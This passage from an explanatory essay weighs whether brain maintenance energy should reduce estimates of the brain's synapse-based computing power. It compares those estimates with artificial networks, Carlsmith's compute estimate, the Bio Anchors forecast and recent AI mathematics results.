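Other versions compare speed by multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate and counting each spike that reaches a synapse as one or more computer operations. In 1989, Ralph Merkle multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 spikes a second and got 10¹⁶ operations a second. In 2017, Max Tegmark got 10¹⁵. The estimates of this kind that Carlsmith collected range from 10¹² to 10¹⁷, mostly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates. They all depend on the assumption that a synaptic event is comparable to a computer operation, so any agreement among them is weak evidence for that assumption.

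### Why maintenance doesn't reduce the count

People who give the maintenance reply accept this way of comparing but think the brain's count is too high. They reason that if 25 to 50% of the brain's energy goes to upkeep, then 25 to 50% of its neurons or synapses do no computing, and a fair comparison should leave them out.

The same neuron uses energy both to fire spikes and to renew its membranes and proteins, so it is a mistake to infer from the share of energy spent on maintenance that the same share of neurons is idle. Similarly, active AI chips use only about 59% of the energy in Google's figures, but this does not mean that 41% of the model's parameters are idle.

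Some synapses transmit nothing, probably including most of those from granule cells onto Purkinje cells. But we can't tell from an energy budget how many of a brain's synapses are silent, because silent terminals use energy too, as Pulido and Ryan showed in cultures. To find silent synapses, researchers have to examine the synapses directly.

Even if the reply were right, it would change the comparison very little. Halving the estimate of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would give 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁴, and the original estimate is already uncertain by a factor of ten. To bring 10¹⁴ synapses down to the 10¹² parameters of a large current model, 99% of them would have to be idle. The lowest signalling share in any of the cortical budgets is 13%, which comes from Lennie's figures when the resting potential counts as upkeep. Applying even that share to 10¹⁴ synapses would leave 1.3 × 10¹³.

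Maintenance does matter when simulating a brain. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020* distinguishes the computing power needed to simulate everything a brain does, including biological homeostasis, from the power needed to simulate only what is relevant to its computation. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating a brain would take 10¹⁵ operations a second for a coarse model of groups of neurons, and 10⁴³ for a model of every molecule's random behaviour. Leaving out protein renewal therefore saves a great deal of computing without removing any neurons or synapses from the model.

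### Three adjustments to one brain

Energy, brain regions and firing rates are separate reasons for adjusting a neuron or synapse count, but people often conflate them. The example in the table starts with a brain that has 86 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses (the low estimate), and a firing rate of 10 spikes a second, which several older calculations assumed. Each row applies one adjustment to these figures, except the last, which combines lower firing rates with unreliable neurotransmitter release.

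| Adjustment | Neurons | Synapses | Synaptic events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 10¹⁵ |
| Subtract 25 to 50% for maintenance energy | 43 to 65 billion | 50 to 75 trillion | 5 to 7.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Remove the cerebellum | 17 billion | 98 trillion | 9.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Remove regions that regulate the body | 84 billion | 86 trillion | 8.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Use 0.16 to 1.2 spikes a second | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1.6 × 10¹³ to 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
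| Also count only the 25% of spikes that release transmitter | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 4 × 10¹² to 3 × 10¹³ |

The energy discount is not justified for any of these columns, but it belongs in calculations such as the number of synaptic events a brain performs per joule of signalling energy.

The cerebellum contains four fifths of the brain's neurons but only a small share of its synapses. Nearly all of its neurons are granule cells with about four excitatory inputs each, which gives 0.3 trillion synapses. If it also has 15 million Purkinje cells with 100,000 synapses each, they add another 1.5 trillion. These figures are rough, but the cerebellum's share of synapses would have to be many times larger to come close to its share of neurons.

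Whether to count the cerebellum depends on the task. Some people born without one reportedly have only mild intellectual difficulties, though others have severe ones, and movement often suffers. Carlsmith doubts that an estimate covering everything people can do should exclude the cerebellum, because skills such as calligraphy or neurosurgery may depend on it. Excluding it is more reasonable in a comparison with a model that only reads and writes.

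A comparison with a language model can also reasonably exclude the regions that regulate the body, since the model has no body to regulate. The table removes everything outside the cortex and cerebellum, plus a tenth of the cortex, and assumes that the removed neurons have as many synapses as the average cortical neuron. This probably removes too much, since some of the excluded areas help with perception and movement. Removing the cerebellum as well would leave about 14 billion neurons, a sixth of the original number, but still about 85 trillion synapses.

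Low firing rates matter only when comparing how fast brains and artificial networks compute, because a synapse that receives one spike every six seconds still stores its strength between spikes. Similarly, the total number of parameters in a mixture-of-experts model measures how much it stores, but the number it uses per token is a better guide to how much computation it does.

Unreliable release is a harder case. A spike that releases no transmitter has no direct effect on the next neuron, so a count of physical events can leave it out. But the probability of release is also part of a synapse's strength. A computer could use the average effect of each spike, and would then perform an operation whether or not a real synapse would have released transmitter. Carlsmith thinks that reproducing the randomness would probably take little extra computing.

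### Energy limits as a design constraint

A stronger form of the maintenance reply doesn't depend on any neurons being idle. Energy and space limit how a brain can compute, so its numbers of neurons and synapses may reflect those limits as much as the difficulty of its tasks. An artificial network with different limits might need a very different number of parts for the same task.

Haueis and Colaço (2025), in *Metabolic considerations for cognitive modeling*, support this view. They argue that metabolism limits which types of computation a brain can perform and guides how information flows through it. They want researchers to reject models of thought that would exceed the brain's energy limits, and to use knowledge of metabolism to suggest new models. Their argument concerns how to explain thinking in brains, and they don't propose adjusting neuron or synapse counts downward.

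*Considering metabolism in cognitive models* (2025), a summary from Colaço's university, LMU Munich, gives the example of the trade-off between thin and thick axons, which means that a brain can't have both the fastest and the most economical wiring. Its other example is models that treat memories as stable biochemical equilibrium states, which are unrealistic for a brain because living tissue has to keep using energy to stay away from equilibrium. Weights stored on a drive don't have this limit.

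Energy limits may also affect how neurons represent information. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) describes artificial networks that developed predictive coding as they learned to minimise their energy use. In predictive coding, a network reduces redundancy and concentrates on inputs it did not predict. The paper suggests that pressure to save energy also explains the brain's low firing rates. In AlphaGalileo's *Thinking Takes Energy*, a news release about the study, Haueis says this kind of understanding helps explain why machine learning, "unconstrained by biology", follows different paths.

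Artificial networks also face limits, such as memory, chips and training data, but these limits favour different designs. Inoue and colleagues point out that conventional hardware computes with every weight, including those that contribute almost nothing. Engineers often leave such weights in. Researchers have removed large fractions of the parameters in the image-recognition networks AlexNet and VGG-16 with negligible loss of accuracy. If a count should exclude parts that do little, it should also exclude many artificial weights.

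The stronger reply leaves open whether the brain's count is too high or too low. When spikes take much more energy than resting potentials, a brain can save energy by spreading information over more neurons that each fire rarely. When connections take a lot of energy, it can save energy by having fewer synapses per neuron, as in the artificial networks that Wildenberg and colleagues penalised for their connections. A brain under both pressures might have more neurons and fewer synapses than an unconstrained system would need. The reply is a good reason to doubt that one synapse equals one parameter, but that doubt applies equally to a count corrected for maintenance.

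### How much one neuron can do

David Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) tested how large an artificial network has to be to imitate a single cortical neuron. They gave random synaptic inputs to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron from the fifth layer of the cortex, then trained networks to predict the model's voltage and the timing of its spikes to the nearest millisecond.

The network needed seven layers of 128 channels each to match the model neuron well. In a 2020 version of the study, a network of this size explained 94.6% of the variation in the neuron's voltage. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which are glutamate receptors whose response depends on the voltage of the membrane around them. When the researchers removed these receptors' currents from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could match it.

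*Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that the seven-layer network has 9.2 million trainable parameters. The model neuron had 1,278 synaptic inputs, so the network used about 7,200 parameters per input. At 9.2 million parameters per neuron, imitating the cortex's 16 billion neurons would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ parameters, at least 150 times the number of synapses in the whole brain.

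That would be a poor estimate of the brain's parameter count, for several reasons. The network's accuracy had nearly levelled off at four layers, and a more thorough search might find a smaller network that works. It also had to predict details of the voltage that might make no difference to other neurons. Most of its parameters describe how a cell of that shape behaves, whereas experience changes a real neuron largely by adjusting its synapses. Carlsmith adds that a system needed to predict something isn't necessarily equivalent to it. For example, predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can.

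Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this more directly by teaching a living cortical neuron a task that such a network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence that single neurons can do far more than simple models allow. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that it would work.

The size of the network also depends on how closely it has to match the neuron. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes how Poirazi and Mel (2003) used a network with only two layers, one for the branches of the dendrites and one for the cell body, to predict the output of a detailed model neuron. Their network explained 94% of the variation in average firing rate, compared with 82% for a single layer. Average firing rates are easier to predict than the timing of every spike. If the brain relies mainly on firing rates, the small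 two-layer network is the better guide to what a neuron contributes.

Human neurons may be more complex than those of rats. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* tested artificial networks of several depths, all with 128 units per layer. At every depth, the networks imitated a model of a human neuron less accurately than a model of the corresponding rat neuron. Human neurons have larger and more complex dendrites, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to changes in voltage.

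The branching shape of dendrites may limit how much they add. Dario Amodei, another of Carlsmith's advisers, suggested treating each branch as a unit that adds up its inputs and then applies one nonlinear function. Suppose an addition takes one operation and a nonlinear function takes ten. A simple neuron with 1,000 inputs then needs 1,010 operations. With ten branches of 100 inputs each, it needs:

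10 × (100 + 10) + (10 + 10) = 1,120

The difference is only 11%. A branching tree can't have more such units than inputs, so it could increase the count at most about elevenfold. This limit assumes that distant branches don't influence one another quickly, and that the simpler neuron already performs an operation for every input at each time step. The increase could be much larger compared with a count of only the spikes that arrive.

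### How much one synapse can do

A synapse may also do more than a single weight. In the Open Philanthropy notes, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggests that a synapse's response to a spike could depend on recent activity, the surrounding chemicals and the time since the last spike in the dendrite. The synapse could then have dozens of possible states. His best guess was that reproducing one spike at one synapse takes 10 to 100 operations. Learning may also require several variables per synapse. In one model, these variables change at different speeds, which helps prevent new learning from overwriting old memories. Carlsmith estimated, very tentatively, that this would take 2 to 30 times as much computing as a single variable per synapse.

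A synapse could also be worth less than one parameter. *More than MACs* uses 4.7 bits per synapse, while many artificial networks store each parameter in 16 bits. At those sizes, 10¹⁴ synapses hold the same number of bits as 2.9 × 10¹³ parameters. The comparison isn't exact, because engineers can often store parameters in fewer bits with little loss.

Groups of neurons may also duplicate one another's work. Carlsmith cites research by Wärnberg and Kumar suggesting that the activity of thousands of neurons in a local network can vary in only about ten independent ways. Some of this redundancy probably compensates for noise, which is much less of a problem in digital chips. Marblestone suggests that many neurons and synapses may exist mainly to make learning easier. If so, a much smaller system might be able to reproduce a skill once a person has learned it.

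Counting parts can be misleading if we don't know how they work together. In Carlsmith's example, Nvidia's V100 chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per cycle, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁹ a second. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴, because each useful operation takes many transistors. An estimate based on synapses could be too high for the same reason.

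### Carlsmith's estimate and the forecast that used it

In 2020, Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how much computing power would be enough to do what a human brain does. Carlsmith's answer was 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The main calculation multiplies the number of synapses, the average firing rate and the number of operations per spike:

low estimate: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³

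high estimate: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷

Carlsmith separately estimated the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Assuming 10¹¹ neurons and 100 to 1,000,000 operations per neuron per second, he again got 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for the brain. The seven-layer network from Beniaguev's study would need about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second for each neuron and 2 × 10²¹ for the brain, far above this range. Carlsmith treated that as a sign that neurons might be more complex than he assumed, but not as strong evidence by itself.

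The calculation needs no discount for maintenance because it counts a process inside a cell only if that process affects the signals the cell sends, which excludes ordinary upkeep. Energy affects the estimate through the firing rate. Carlsmith chose 0.1 to 1 spikes a second largely because of Lennie's energy limit, whereas many earlier authors had assumed 10 to 100.

He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10%. In 2020, ten V100 chips, at about $10,000 each, could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. He warned that this didn't make human-level AI imminent, because the chips would also need enough memory, and training a system takes far more computing than running it once.

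Ajeya Cotra, a colleague, used his analysis in *Biological Anchors*, a forecast of when companies could afford to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board. Her central estimate was in the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, concludes that this now looks much too late. Cotra had expected effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently researchers use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from algorithms, whose efficiency improved by about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. With the newer growth rates, an updated version of the model gives a date for AGI of about 2030.

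*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* replies that this is too generous to the forecast. It argues that the hard part was estimating how much computing AGI would need, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. It mentions that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo kept the model but replaced its biology-based figures with his own.

Both accounts give reasons not to treat a brain-based number as a fixed target. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the computing needed to train a system to a given ability falls about 240-fold in five years, while the brain's synapse count and energy budget stay the same. A twofold correction for maintenance would be small compared with that change.

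### What current AI systems show

The argument from synapse counts can also be tested with current systems. If a network needs 10¹⁴ parameters to match a person, much smaller networks should do much worse than people on difficult intellectual work.

Open-weight models are the best test, because anyone can download them and count their parameters. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about 1 trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. Its total parameter count is at most 1% of the number of synapses in a human brain. One of the models whose energy use Chung and colleagues measured in 2026 has only 32 billion parameters in total. Several of the open-weight models that Yang and Armour tested scored above 80% on the AIME mathematics contest.

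The most impressive results come from systems whose size is not public. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, long one of the central open problems in theoretical computer science. OpenAI released the proof on October 6, 2026, with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning that a fast way to do it would also give fast solutions to a huge range of problems thought to have none. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. He also describes OpenAI's proof that L = BPL, meaning that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

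OpenAI generally doesn't publish the size of its leading models, so these proofs can't be compared with a parameter count. But a model with 10¹⁴ parameters would be awkward to run, because at one byte each they would fill 100 terabytes, or about 350 of the largest chip memories listed in *More than MACs*. The system was therefore probably much smaller.

The open-weight models show that a network can do well at contest mathematics with fewer parameters than a brain has synapses, but they don't show that a trillion parameters would be enough for everything a person does. A brain also processes vision, controls movement and regulates the body, and it learns all its skills in one lifetime. Counts are an unreliable guide to ability even among brains, since an African elephant has three times as many neurons as a human.

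Having no cells to maintain would not explain most of how the models succeed with so many fewer connections than the brain. Even if maintenance made half of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses irrelevant, the remaining 5 × 10¹³ would still be 50 times the number of connections in a model with 10¹² parameters.

There are several other possible explanations. One is that large language models train on trillions of words, while a person who read 250 words a minute without a break for 80 years would get through only about 10 billion. Marblestone suggests that brains may need so many neurons because learning continuously from experience is hard. Another explanation is that a model can reuse its parameters many times by writing out long chains of reasoning before it answers. More generally, Sandberg suggests that a machine might work directly with high-level representations, in which case its computing needs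 would have little to do with the billions of neural firings behind a human thought.

Comparing a finished AI model with a brain can't separate these explanations, because the two differ in all of these ways at once. A better experiment would train similar networks on the same task and change only the penalty for keeping connections. Wildenberg and colleagues came close to this, and found that their penalty changed how many connections each unit had. Inoue and colleagues instead compared learning rules in networks with equally sparse connections, using tasks that combined sound and video. Networks trained with a rule modelled on biological synapses kept less information about the input for each unit of useful information, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy. Neither experiment measured the energy used for biological upkeep, but both tested how limits on connections affect what a network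 learns, which can't be worked out from a percentage in an energy budget.
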